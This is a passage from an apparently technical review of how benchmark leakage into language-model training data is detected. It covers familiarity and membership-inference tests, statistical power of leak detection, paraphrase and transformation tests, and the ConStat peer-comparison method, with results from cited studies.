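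The design requires open training data, checkpoints and a record of the training order, so outsiders cannot apply it to models such as Llama. It also averages performance over a whole corpus, and Wang and colleagues note that the measures may still work on parts of the corpus, such as code.

Benchmark items can be one such part. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched seen and unseen texts for OLMo 2 on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind classifier scored 0.50 on average, no better than chance. The zlib ratio was the best of 15 measures that needed no labelled examples, but its average AUC was only 0.68. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, its AUC was much higher, at 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A familiarity signal can therefore be strong evidence of training when the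 comparison texts are closely matched.

The researchers then replaced the matched seen texts with randomly chosen ones. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. A mismatch can therefore hide real leakage as well as imitate it.

### The missing counterfactual

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better comparison texts do not solve the whole problem. To prove to a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on a particular text, the text's owner has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used the text.

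Let D be the training data, x the text in question and T(f, x) the familiarity score that model f gives it. The test accuses the developer if the score falls in some range S. Its false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D without x

The probability is over the random elements of training. Estimating it would mean training the model repeatedly on the same data without x and counting how often the test still flagged x. An outsider has only the model the developer released, does not know D or the full training procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

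Auditors therefore estimate the false-positive rate indirectly, most often by running the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen and counting the false alarms. But this measures the error rate across texts for one model, whereas the false-positive rate is defined across models for one text. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a text to which half of all models would assign high probability without training on it, while every other unseen text would get a low probability. Tests on those other texts would produce no false alarms, but the false-positive rate for this text would be 50%.

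Another substitute is to compare texts published just before the model's training cutoff with texts published just after it. This reduces differences in date, but supports conclusions only about texts from those few weeks. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate. If the developer collected news articles a year before the cutoff, for example, then articles published just before the cutoff were never in the training data.

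A third approach compares the published text with alternatives that its author could equally well have published. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that finds the published book more predictable than the same book with the other name need not have trained on the book. Encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites all use the name Harry Potter, so a model trained on them alone would show the same preference. For a fair comparison, someone would have to replace the name throughout the internet and train the model again.

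The same can happen with benchmarks that people discuss online. A model may assign a low NLL to a question because its training data included blog posts about that question. An evaluator might count those posts as leakage too, but the low NLL does not show which kind of text caused it.

The argument concerns proof, and someone deciding how far to trust a leaderboard can act on weaker evidence than a court would require. But the argument still undermines any error rate that an auditor has estimated only from other texts. Statistical adjustment cannot correct this problem. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a procedure that limits the expected share of false identifications among the texts it flags, but the guarantee assumes valid p-values for texts the model did not train on.

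### Randomised designs and item order

The missing counterfactual matters less if someone chose the text at random before publication. A news site could, for example, add a random nine-digit number to each article. Zhang, Das and colleagues propose ranking the chosen number against all the others by how predictable each is to the model, and declaring a detection if it ranks in the top k. If the model did not train on the chosen number, the model's ranking of the numbers does not depend on which one was chosen, so the chance that the chosen number is in the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N. Requiring the number to rank in the top 1% therefore keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1%, without the auditor having to train another model.

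Such a planted string, called a canary, has to be meaningless and inconspicuous. Otherwise people may quote it elsewhere, as they do Harry Potter, and a model could learn it from the quotations. The owner must also insert the canary before the developer collects the data, so the method doesn't work for existing benchmarks that lack one. Watermarking has the same limitation. It uses a random key to favour certain words throughout a text, and a later test checks the model for traces of the key.

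Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept verbatim reproduction as evidence. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long and unusual passage word for word, coincidence is implausible because so many other continuations were possible. Collecting this evidence needs no advance planning, but it works only where the model has memorised the passage. The supporting calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that the possible continuations were about equally likely.

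The item-order test of Oren and colleagues relies on the same kind of randomness, since it assumes that the published order is arbitrary. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, they ensured this by shuffling the test sets before training a model on them. An auditor of an existing benchmark usually has to trust that its makers put the items in an arbitrary order. A model may also favour some orders, such as those that place duplicate items side by side, for reasons unrelated to training.

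Partly for that reason, Oren and colleagues prefer a version that divides the benchmark into blocks. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of many shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. This version can yield very small p-values with little computation, but its guarantee is approximate and assumes that the items are independent draws from one source. Braun points out that both versions miss leakage through paraphrases or copies of the benchmark laid out differently.

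Developers can obtain firmer guarantees than outsiders because they control the randomisation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether someone else's model or text derives from a developer's own model. It computes exact p-values from the random order of the developer's training data, so the test requires the developer's record of that order.

For auditors without such a record, Braun sets the condition that, if there were no leakage, a person who saw only the text could not tell the reference items from the suspect items. Randomly withholding half of the items before training meets this condition exactly, but only the developer can do it. A held-out portion of the training corpus meets it approximately, as does a new benchmark written to match the original. Most benchmarks have no such counterpart, but GSM8K has GSM1k, whose items match the originals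 in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answer.

### Dataset inference on real benchmarks

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole set of texts. The auditor computes several familiarity measures for each text in the suspect set and in a reference set that the model has not seen. The auditor then trains a simple classifier on part of the data to combine the measures into a score that separates the two sets, and uses a t-test on the remaining texts to check whether the suspect set scores as more familiar. The reference set must resemble the suspect set in every respect except membership in the training data, so the method has the problems described above.

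Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method, which they call LLM Dataset Inference, and two others. The second, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, is for auditors who have no reference set. It trains a language model to write new endings for some of the suspect documents and uses them as the reference. One classifier tries to separate real from generated endings by their text alone, and another also receives the familiarity measures. If the measures improve the separation, the method reports that the model was trained on the suspect documents. The third, CoDeC, checks whether adding an example from the same dataset makes an item harder to predict.

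They tested the methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters whose exposure to the data they considered known. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct. In the table, an inconclusive CoDeC score counts as incorrect.

| Method | Pythia on the Pile | OLMo 2 on benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 |
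| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 |

The 60% figure depends on the mix of tasks, so it is not a general accuracy rate. The 335 results are also not independent, because different sizes of one model often gave identical results. Some of the correct answers came from methods that gave the same answer in all or nearly all cases. CoDeC reported contamination for every set in the Pile test and was right half the time, because half of the sets came from the training portion. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did well on OLMo 2 mainly because it nearly always reported no training, which was the expected answer for 12 of its 15 cases.

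LLM Dataset Inference worked well on the Pile, where the training and held-out portions were alike. On OLMo 2, it correctly detected the training split of GSM8K, which the developers had included in post-training, in all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had not been trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of these benchmarks differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that this difference caused the false positives.

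Stray copies of MMLU questions in the training data may have contributed to the alarms on that benchmark. OLMo 2's pre-training data include DCLM-baseline, the corpus in which Xu and colleagues found more than a quarter of the MMLU questions they sampled. A benchmark can be in the training data even when the developers did not add it on purpose.

CoDeC had the opposite weakness. On the Pile, it gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen portions of each source. With the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it flagged the GSM8K test split, which the model had not seen, but not the training split, which the model had seen. Zawalski and colleagues had already had the same trouble distinguishing seen from unseen questions on MMLU.

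Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the Pile because its generated endings were too easy to recognise. With only 2,000 documents per source, the text-only classifier separated real from generated endings with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so the familiarity measures could add little. The method missed every training portion and falsely flagged the held-out portion of one source, the discussion site Hacker News, for all four models. With endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each source, the text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Benchmarks are rarely large enough to train such a generator.

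On the medical models, LLM Dataset Inference produced no false positives, but in every model it missed training on one of the two benchmarks. On the Polish models, it missed much of the instruction data and flagged alignment data that some of the models had not been trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues ran all the methods with default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results.

Finally, they compared Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, three families of commercial models whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on the GSM8K training split, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split, which nobody outside Google can check. A difference between the GSM8K splits could explain why a method flags a model,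 but it does not readily explain why the method flags two families and not the third. However, the families differ in general ability and in the related text they have seen, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

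## How likelihood tests miss real leaks

A negative result from a likelihood test may mean that the benchmark did not leak, or that it leaked and the test was too weak to detect it. The title of a short paper by Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, became the standard warning about this ambiguity in medical statistics. The ambiguity depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. *Replication of null results* notes that even a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

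Leakage audits seldom report their statistical power. Dataset inference missed a medical benchmark in every model that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, and the result looked the same as it would have for a clean benchmark. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) worked out how an auditor could estimate a test's power before running it.

### The smallest leak a test can detect

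Suppose a fraction α of a benchmark's items was in the training data. The auditor draws m items and computes one score for each, such as its NLL. Seen items have a lower NLL on average than clean ones, but the two groups overlap so much that a single score means little. Averaging over many items reduces the noise. How far it has to be reduced depends on the efficacy of the score:

e = |mean score of seen items − mean score of clean items| / standard deviation of clean scores

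If clean items have an average NLL of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and seen items average 1.7, the efficacy is (2.0 − 1.7) / 0.6 = 0.5. To estimate efficacy, the auditor needs matched controls, which are known seen items and known clean items that are otherwise alike.

A leak of fraction α moves the benchmark's average score by α times the gap between seen and clean items. The average of m clean scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single clean score. Measured in units of that chance variation, the leak moves the average by α × e × √m. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor reports a leak only if the average has moved by at least 1.645 units. To detect the leak 80% of the time, the expected movement must exceed that threshold by another 0.841 units. The two numbers add up to 2.486, so

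smallest detectable α ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, a leak would have to include about 22% of the questions (2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4)), or about 111, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If only 25 questions had leaked, the chance would be about 14%.

The table gives the smallest detectable leak for other combinations. "None" means the test would have less than 80% power even if the whole benchmark had leaked.

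| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

Because of the square root, detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many items. At an efficacy of 0.5, a 5% leak requires about 9,900 items, far more than many benchmarks contain.

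These figures are for an auditor who knows the average score of clean items exactly. An auditor who estimates it from n clean controls must replace m in the formula with 1 / (1/m + 1/n). With 500 benchmark items and 250 controls, the smallest detectable leak at an efficacy of 0.5 rises from 22% to 39%. Adding more benchmark items but no controls could not bring it below 31%.

Efficacy is related to the AUC, though two scores with the same AUC can have different efficacies. If the scores of seen and clean items follow normal curves of equal width, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. The highest AUC that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia on their shuffled corpus was 0.513, not clearly better than chance. Under the same assumption, that AUC corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.05, which is too low to detect even a fully leaked benchmark of 500 items with 80% power.

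A better score can help only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues prove an upper limit on the power of any test, however it combines its measurements. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is

power ≤ 0.05 + ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

Here ρ measures how differently the model behaves on seen and clean items. For each possible outcome, let r be its probability for a seen item divided by its probability for a clean one. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over clean items. No score has an efficacy greater than ρ. If ρ is 0.5, no test of 500 items can detect a 5% leak more than about 35% of the time. If the model behaves identically on seen and clean items, ρ is zero and no test can detect a leak, however many items it uses.

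The model also assumes that leaked items do not affect scores on clean ones. This assumption can be wrong. For example, fine-tuning on half of the MuSR benchmark also raised accuracy on the other half.

### Predicted and actual power

Shihab and colleagues first checked whether efficacy predicts power on six pairings of a model and a text collection. They estimated efficacy on one part of the data, predicted how often the test would detect leaks of various sizes, and compared the predictions with results on the rest. The predictions matched the observed power curves well, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.98 (an R² of 1 is a perfect match). The predictions were less accurate where power was between 20% and 90%, with average errors of 6 to 25 percentage points.

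In all six pairings, however, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier given only the texts could separate them with an AUC of about 0.95. The experiment still supports the link between efficacy and power, but much of the efficacy may have come from differences in content rather than memorisation.

For a fairer test, they split a single collection at random into two sets of 700 texts and trained the model further on four copies of each text in one set. They did this for 12 pairings of small models with Wikipedia or news articles, and nine passed their validity checks. For each of these nine, they used the formula to choose how many items to test to detect a 20% leak with 80% power. The number was too small every time, and the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%.

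Shihab and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the formula's use of the normal curve, which can describe an average of few scores poorly. The formula gave sample sizes of only 14 to 72 items, because texts that a small model has just been trained on four times are easy to detect. The estimates of efficacy were not the main problem, since they had changed little from one set of items to another in an earlier round of these experiments. Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the experiment does not show how large the error would be for the weaker signals and larger samples typical of a benchmark audit.

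They address this by simulating the audit to choose a sample size. They draw a mock benchmark from the control items, with 20% seen and 80% clean, and compare it with a mock set of clean controls, using the same permutation test as the real audit. The test shuffles the labels "benchmark" and "control" 199 times and checks how often the shuffled difference in average scores is at least as large as the original. The share of mock audits that detect the leak estimates the test's power at that sample size. They increase the size until even a cautious estimate of the power reaches 80%, then confirm the result on control items they have not yet used. If the confirmation fails, they try samples one and a half times as large, then twice as large.

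For GPT-2 and Wikipedia, the formula recommended 31 items, which gave 69% power. The simulation recommended 104, which gave 92%, although about 52 would have been enough. In eight of the nine pairings, the simulated sample sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation never reliably reached 80%, so the procedure recommended no sample size. With the 22 items the formula had recommended for that pairing, the test detected the leak 1% of the time.

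Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the leaked fraction that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The bound is valid, but at the sample sizes they used it was always zero, even when they had put seen items in the sample. They calculate that certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would take between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. A bound of zero on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore uninformative.

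### How the form of a leak affects the signal

How well a likelihood score detects leakage also depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. They trained it for 400 more steps on ordinary text from the Pile, mixed with material from 200 questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They inserted each item four times and held out another 200 questions for comparison. In separate runs, they inserted the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, the same words in shuffled order, or the answer alone.

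For each run, they also trained a clean copy from the same starting point, with the same background text in the same order but no SQuAD items. They needed this copy because the inserted and held-out questions were different. One group may be easier to predict by chance, and further training on ordinary text can change the gap between them. The leak signal is therefore the gap in the contaminated model minus the gap in the clean copy.

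In the answer-only runs, the contaminated models were slightly better at predicting questions whose answers they had been trained on than held-out questions, with an apparent efficacy of 0.19. The clean copies had about the same gap, although they had been trained on none of the answers. An auditor without the clean copies could have mistaken the gap for evidence of a weak leak.

The table gives the average signal over five repetitions, in standard deviations of the clean model's scores. The last column gives the formula's result for a 500-item benchmark, using the signal as the efficacy.

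| Inserted material | Signal | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 11% |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 16% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answer only | −0.01 | none |

The order was the same in all five repetitions, but the amount of leaked text differed between conditions. Only 138 of the 200 questions had a paraphrase that passed the researchers' checks, and an answer alone contains far fewer tokens than a question with its answer. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the amount of leaked text rather than its form. The experiment also covered only one small model, one benchmark and four copies. It did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether leaked answers can raise a score without detectably changing NLL.

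### Repetition, forgetting and later training

Even an exact copy may leave little trace in a large training run. Duan and colleagues attributed the weak results of membership inference partly to the size of the training data and the small number of passes over it. The methods may also have been too crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this second explanation with a method too expensive for any outsider to use on a commercial model.

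They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models had seen any given text. They could then compare the target model's loss on that text with the losses of models that had and had not seen it, which comes close to the missing counterfactual described earlier. But for models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters that had made a single pass over their data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Likelihood tests therefore miss leaks partly because the signal itself is weak.

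Likelihood signals are stronger for text that is repeated in training. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The item-order test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* gave p-values near zero for test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but detected only some of those that appeared less often.

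Further training on other text weakens the likelihood signal again. Bordt and colleagues saw forgetting in both a small model's accuracy and its loss. The difference in loss between leaked and held-out questions peaked just after the leak and then shrank. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting in a similar experiment, but questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant advantage at the end.

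When the copies appear in training also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen later in training tended to be easier to detect, which agrees with the Hubble experiments. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions repeated throughout training, even compared with those concentrated near the end.

A leak that seems to have disappeared can still affect the finished model. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pre-training four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items inserted into the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models were hardly more accurate on those tests than clean ones. The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' training examples, which did not include the test items.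 In all but one of the comparisons they report, the contaminated model then scored more than 2 percentage points higher than the clean one, and in one case about 4 points higher.

After supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim measured accuracy, not likelihood, and their error bars do not cover variation between training runs. Still, their results are a reason not to treat a negative test on a base model as evidence that the post-trained model's scores are sound.

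Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later reasoning training can weaken the signal of leakage, so testing only the finished model may miss a leak.

### Closed models without matched controls

An outsider testing a closed model usually has no matched controls, because only the developer knows which texts the model has seen. Without these controls, the outsider cannot estimate a score's efficacy and so cannot calculate the test's power.

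A positive result would not reveal the size of the leak either. If the benchmark's average score differs from that of clean items by 0.1 standard deviations, the cause could be a 10% leak with an efficacy of 1 or a 40% leak with an efficacy of 0.25. The difference itself is uncertain if the outsider doesn't know the average for clean items, which may be the case.

Only a conditional conclusion remains possible. For example, if the efficacy is at least 0.5 and the average score of clean items is known, a test of 500 items has at least an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 22% or more. Using the efficacy measured on an open model would be risky, because efficacy varies with the model, the number of copies and the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues advise against applying results from one form of leak to another without checking them, and they did not test their method on closed models.

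Better access to token probabilities would not solve this problem. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a way to audit models through restrictive commercial interfaces with far fewer queries than earlier methods, and reports that its contamination score rivals several methods that need full access. To calculate the statistical power of such an audit, an outsider would still need comparable questions that the developer could confirm were or were not in the training data.

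## Transformation tests and the other reasons a score can fall

Transformation tests examine a model's answers, because likelihood tests cannot show whether leakage changed them. A model that can solve a problem should also be able to solve an equivalent one. If its score drops when an evaluator rewrites the problems, the model may have been relying on the original wording.

Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind while building *DS-1000*, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. They gave Codex-002, an OpenAI code model, 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set whose solutions people had copied several thousand times on GitHub. The model answered correctly 72.5% of the time. When the researchers changed only the presentation, for example from "Create a 5x5 matrix" to "I need a matrix sized 5x5", accuracy fell to 50.8%. When they changed what the problem asked for,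 such as the minimum instead of the maximum, it fell to 23.6%, and in 36% of these cases Codex gave the answer to the original problem.

That 36% is stronger evidence than either drop. Awkward wording or extra difficulty can explain why an answer is wrong, but not why it matches the correct answer to the published exercise. Codex may still have learned the answer from similar code elsewhere rather than from copies of numpy-100, and 20 exercises are a small sample.

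### What each transformation changes

The table lists the main kinds of transformation. The paraphrase and small-edit examples follow DS-1000, the shuffled-options example uses the OpenbookQA question about the hawk, and the other examples are invented.

| Transformation | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming and restructuring code | The variable `total` becomes `v1`, and a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | What the program does, including any bug |
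| Paraphrase | "Create a 5x5 matrix" becomes "I need a matrix sized 5x5" | The task and the answer |
| Shuffled options | "Gecko" moves from option C to option A | All the wording, but not the letter of the answer |
| New numbers in a template | 3 pens at 2 euros each become 7 pens at 4 euros each | The method, but not the answer |
| Small edit that changes the answer | "Maximum" becomes "minimum" | Nearly all the wording, but not the answer |
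| Parallel benchmark | New questions written to the same specification | Subject, format and intended difficulty |

Renaming and restructuring work well for code because an evaluator can run a program's tests to confirm that its behaviour has not changed. De Koning and colleagues made such changes to Java programs. But names carry information, so replacing `total` with `v1` removes a clue that any programmer would use.

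Shuffling the options lowers the score of a model that has memorised the letter of the answer, but not of one that has memorised the answer's text. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2-VL-7B for three passes over the benchmark MMStar, and its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 99.0%. They then rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation. The clean model lost 6.1 percentage points and the contaminated one 6.3, so the test did not distinguish them. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the contaminated model lost 40.2 points. The test's result therefore depended on the training method, which an outsider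 would not know.

When a question's numbers are changed, a model can no longer reuse a memorised answer, but it can still use a memorised method. The new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as when 3 × 2 becomes 37 × 48. Small edits that change the answer are a stronger test, because a model that recalls the old answer gets the question wrong. They also take more work. To change "minimum" to "maximum" in one problem, Lai and colleagues had to edit every related word, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the automatic tests.

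A parallel benchmark, such as GSM1k for GSM8K, shares no text with the original, so it can expose a model that has learned to answer the published questions in any wording. However, any unintended difference between the two sets of questions also affects the comparison.

Two other tests measure something other than a drop in score. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier, since the wrong options now have nothing to do with it, but a model that has memorised all the options as correct answers may have trouble choosing the right one. When Park and colleagues applied the test to LLaVA-v1.5-7B, another vision-language model, the clean version gained 34.1 points on MMStar and the contaminated versions gained between 1.0 and 21.0. An evaluator with no clean version for comparison would have seen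 only improvements.

Hidayat and colleagues instead removed information, keeping only the last seven words of each question, and treated a correct answer as a sign of leakage. They measured the method's performance by its F1 score, which combines the share of leaked items it flags with the share of flagged items that had leaked. The scores ranged from 50.5% to 71.0% across eight model-benchmark pairs. Half of the items had leaked, so flagging every item would have scored 66.7%.

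### Harder questions and wrong answer keys

A score may fall because the rewritten question is harder. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question that asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. One automatic method rewrote it to ask how these products compare with those of other acid-base reactions. A model could answer the original correctly and fail the rewritten version without having memorised the original.

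The direct control is to have people answer both versions and compare their solve rates. Lai and colleagues state that their changes left the difficulty the same for human users, a claim that solve rates can test. Even if the rates are equal, a change that doesn't affect people may still affect a model. For example, using longer numbers in a multiplication problem makes it no harder for a person with a calculator, but may make it harder for a model.

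Rewriting can also make the answer key wrong. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, the original question was "At what age can you vote?" The rewritten version added a passage about democracy and asked about voting in the United States, so the original answer no longer fit the question. A model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong.

An evaluator can guard against this by validating the variants before using them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question and discarded those that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They used the same model to check that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second program to check that the paraphrase and the original logically implied each other. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, their agreement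 that the two questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across the datasets.

Even that error rate matters when drops are small. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 94.0% on the original questions and 89.7% averaged over the versions of each question. When Faghih and colleagues took the model's most frequent result for each question, accuracy was 93.6%. This suggests that most of the drop came from a minority of paraphrases per question, which may have been faulty or just awkward. Stricter validation did not change the study's conclusions, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to be the full explanation.

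The cause is less clear in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), which reports lower accuracy on paraphrased questions from ARC, a test of grade-school science. The paper raises leakage as a possible explanation but does not check for it, and it acknowledges that some paraphrases may have been unfaithful to the originals.

### Awkward wording and brittle models

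A variant can be correct and no harder for people, yet unlike anything in a model's training data. Some methods that Sun and colleagues tested add spelling mistakes or put an irrelevant web link before the question. Others translate the question into Chinese and back, which can produce stilted English. A model may do worse on such text whether or not the original question leaked.

Models are also brittle, in that any rewording can change their answers. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on validated paraphrases and found that average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, while results on individual questions changed much more. For example, Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, solved 76 of 129 competition mathematics questions in their original wording. When each question was scored by the model's most frequent result across the versions of that question, the model lost 18 of those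 76 and gained 12 that it had originally got wrong.

performance drop = (lost − gained) / N = (18 − 12) / 129 = 4.7%

share of results that changed = (lost + gained) / N = (18 + 12) / 129 = 23.3%

Leakage of the original wording should mainly produce losses when a question is paraphrased, because it helps only on the original. Such leakage does not explain why a model would fail a published question and then solve a paraphrase of it. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may be sensitivity to wording. An evaluator can check for this by reporting gains as well as losses. Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly hides any gains and makes even a model that answers erratically appear to get worse.

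Random variation between answers adds to the problem. Most models choose each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, recommend sampling many answers to estimate the probability that the model solves each question. They study a different remedy for leakage, which changes how a contaminated model generates text instead of changing the questions, but they describe the same cancellation. If the remedy leaves half of the questions too easy and makes the other half too hard by the same amount, the average score matches a clean model's even though the probability of solving each question differs.

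Comparison with a clean control can separate leakage from awkward wording and brittleness:

excess drop = drop on the suspect items − drop on the control

Suppose a model loses 12 points when an evaluator paraphrases an old benchmark, and 8 points when the evaluator paraphrases comparable questions that the model cannot have seen. That leaves only 4 points for leakage to explain. Because this control uses different questions, they must be of the same kind as the benchmark's and about equally hard for the model. If the model solves only a tenth of the new questions, its score on them can fall by at most 10 points, so the control may understate the effect of paraphrasing.

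The alternative is to give the same original and altered questions to a model trained before the benchmark was published. If its score falls as much as the suspect model's, the rewriting probably caused the drop. However, older models are often weaker, and weaker models may be more sensitive to changes in the questions. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent than smaller ones. The best control is a copy of the same model that hasn't seen the leaked data. Xiao and Cheng had one for their paraphrase test, but outsiders almost never do.

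### ConStat: comparing a model with its peers

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses a group of other models as the control. It compares a model's score on the original benchmark with the score predicted from its performance on a reference benchmark, based on how the other models scored on both.

They begin by running the reference models on both benchmarks and sorting the scores on each from lowest to highest. They pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, then the second lowest, and so on, even if the two scores belong to different models. They add a model that guesses at random, to cover the bottom of the range, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, H, converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is

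δ = S_original − H(S_reference)

where S_original and S_reference are the suspect model's scores on the two benchmarks.

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark, a raw drop of 12 points. But the reference benchmark is easier, and a typical model that scores 60% on it scores only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly resample both the questions and the reference models and recompute δ. This gives a p-value for the hypothesis that there is no inflation.

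What δ measures depends on the reference benchmark. If the benchmark contains paraphrases of the original questions, δ measures reliance on their exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, δ measures reliance on the particular questions in the original. If it is a different benchmark for the same task, δ measures how far the score generalizes to that task. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the paraphrases and the new questions.

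To validate ConStat, its developers fine-tuned two small models in many different ways on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true inflation. This produced 61 usable models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on paraphrases. The comparison with paraphrases detected 89.1% of the 46, and the comparison with new questions detected 98.4% of all 61. The best of five earlier methods detected 84.8% and 70.5% of the same two groups, even after tuning on questions known to be clean. Estimated and true inflation agreed closely, with an R² of 0.94. These detection rates do not measure how often ConStat flags a clean model.

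Dekoninck and colleagues then applied ConStat to 20 well-known models, testing each against the others. None showed signs of relying on exact wording. Using new questions, they estimated that scores were inflated by 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where the model scored 39.0%, and by 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC. The method also flagged the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where Meta itself had reported contamination.

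ConStat corrects for questions that are harder for every model, and wrong answer keys largely cancel out because they lower every model's score. But the method assumes that, without contamination, the suspect model would follow the same curve as its peers, which is not always true. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36.4 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its results on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmarks' formats. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which they suspect suited Phi-2's training, while MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately. Similarly, a model that was unusually sensitive to rewording could appear to have memorised the original questions.

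The reference models must also be mostly clean. If many of them had seen the benchmark, the expected score would be too high and ConStat would underestimate the inflation. The model that wrote the new questions is another special case, because its own questions are probably easy for it.

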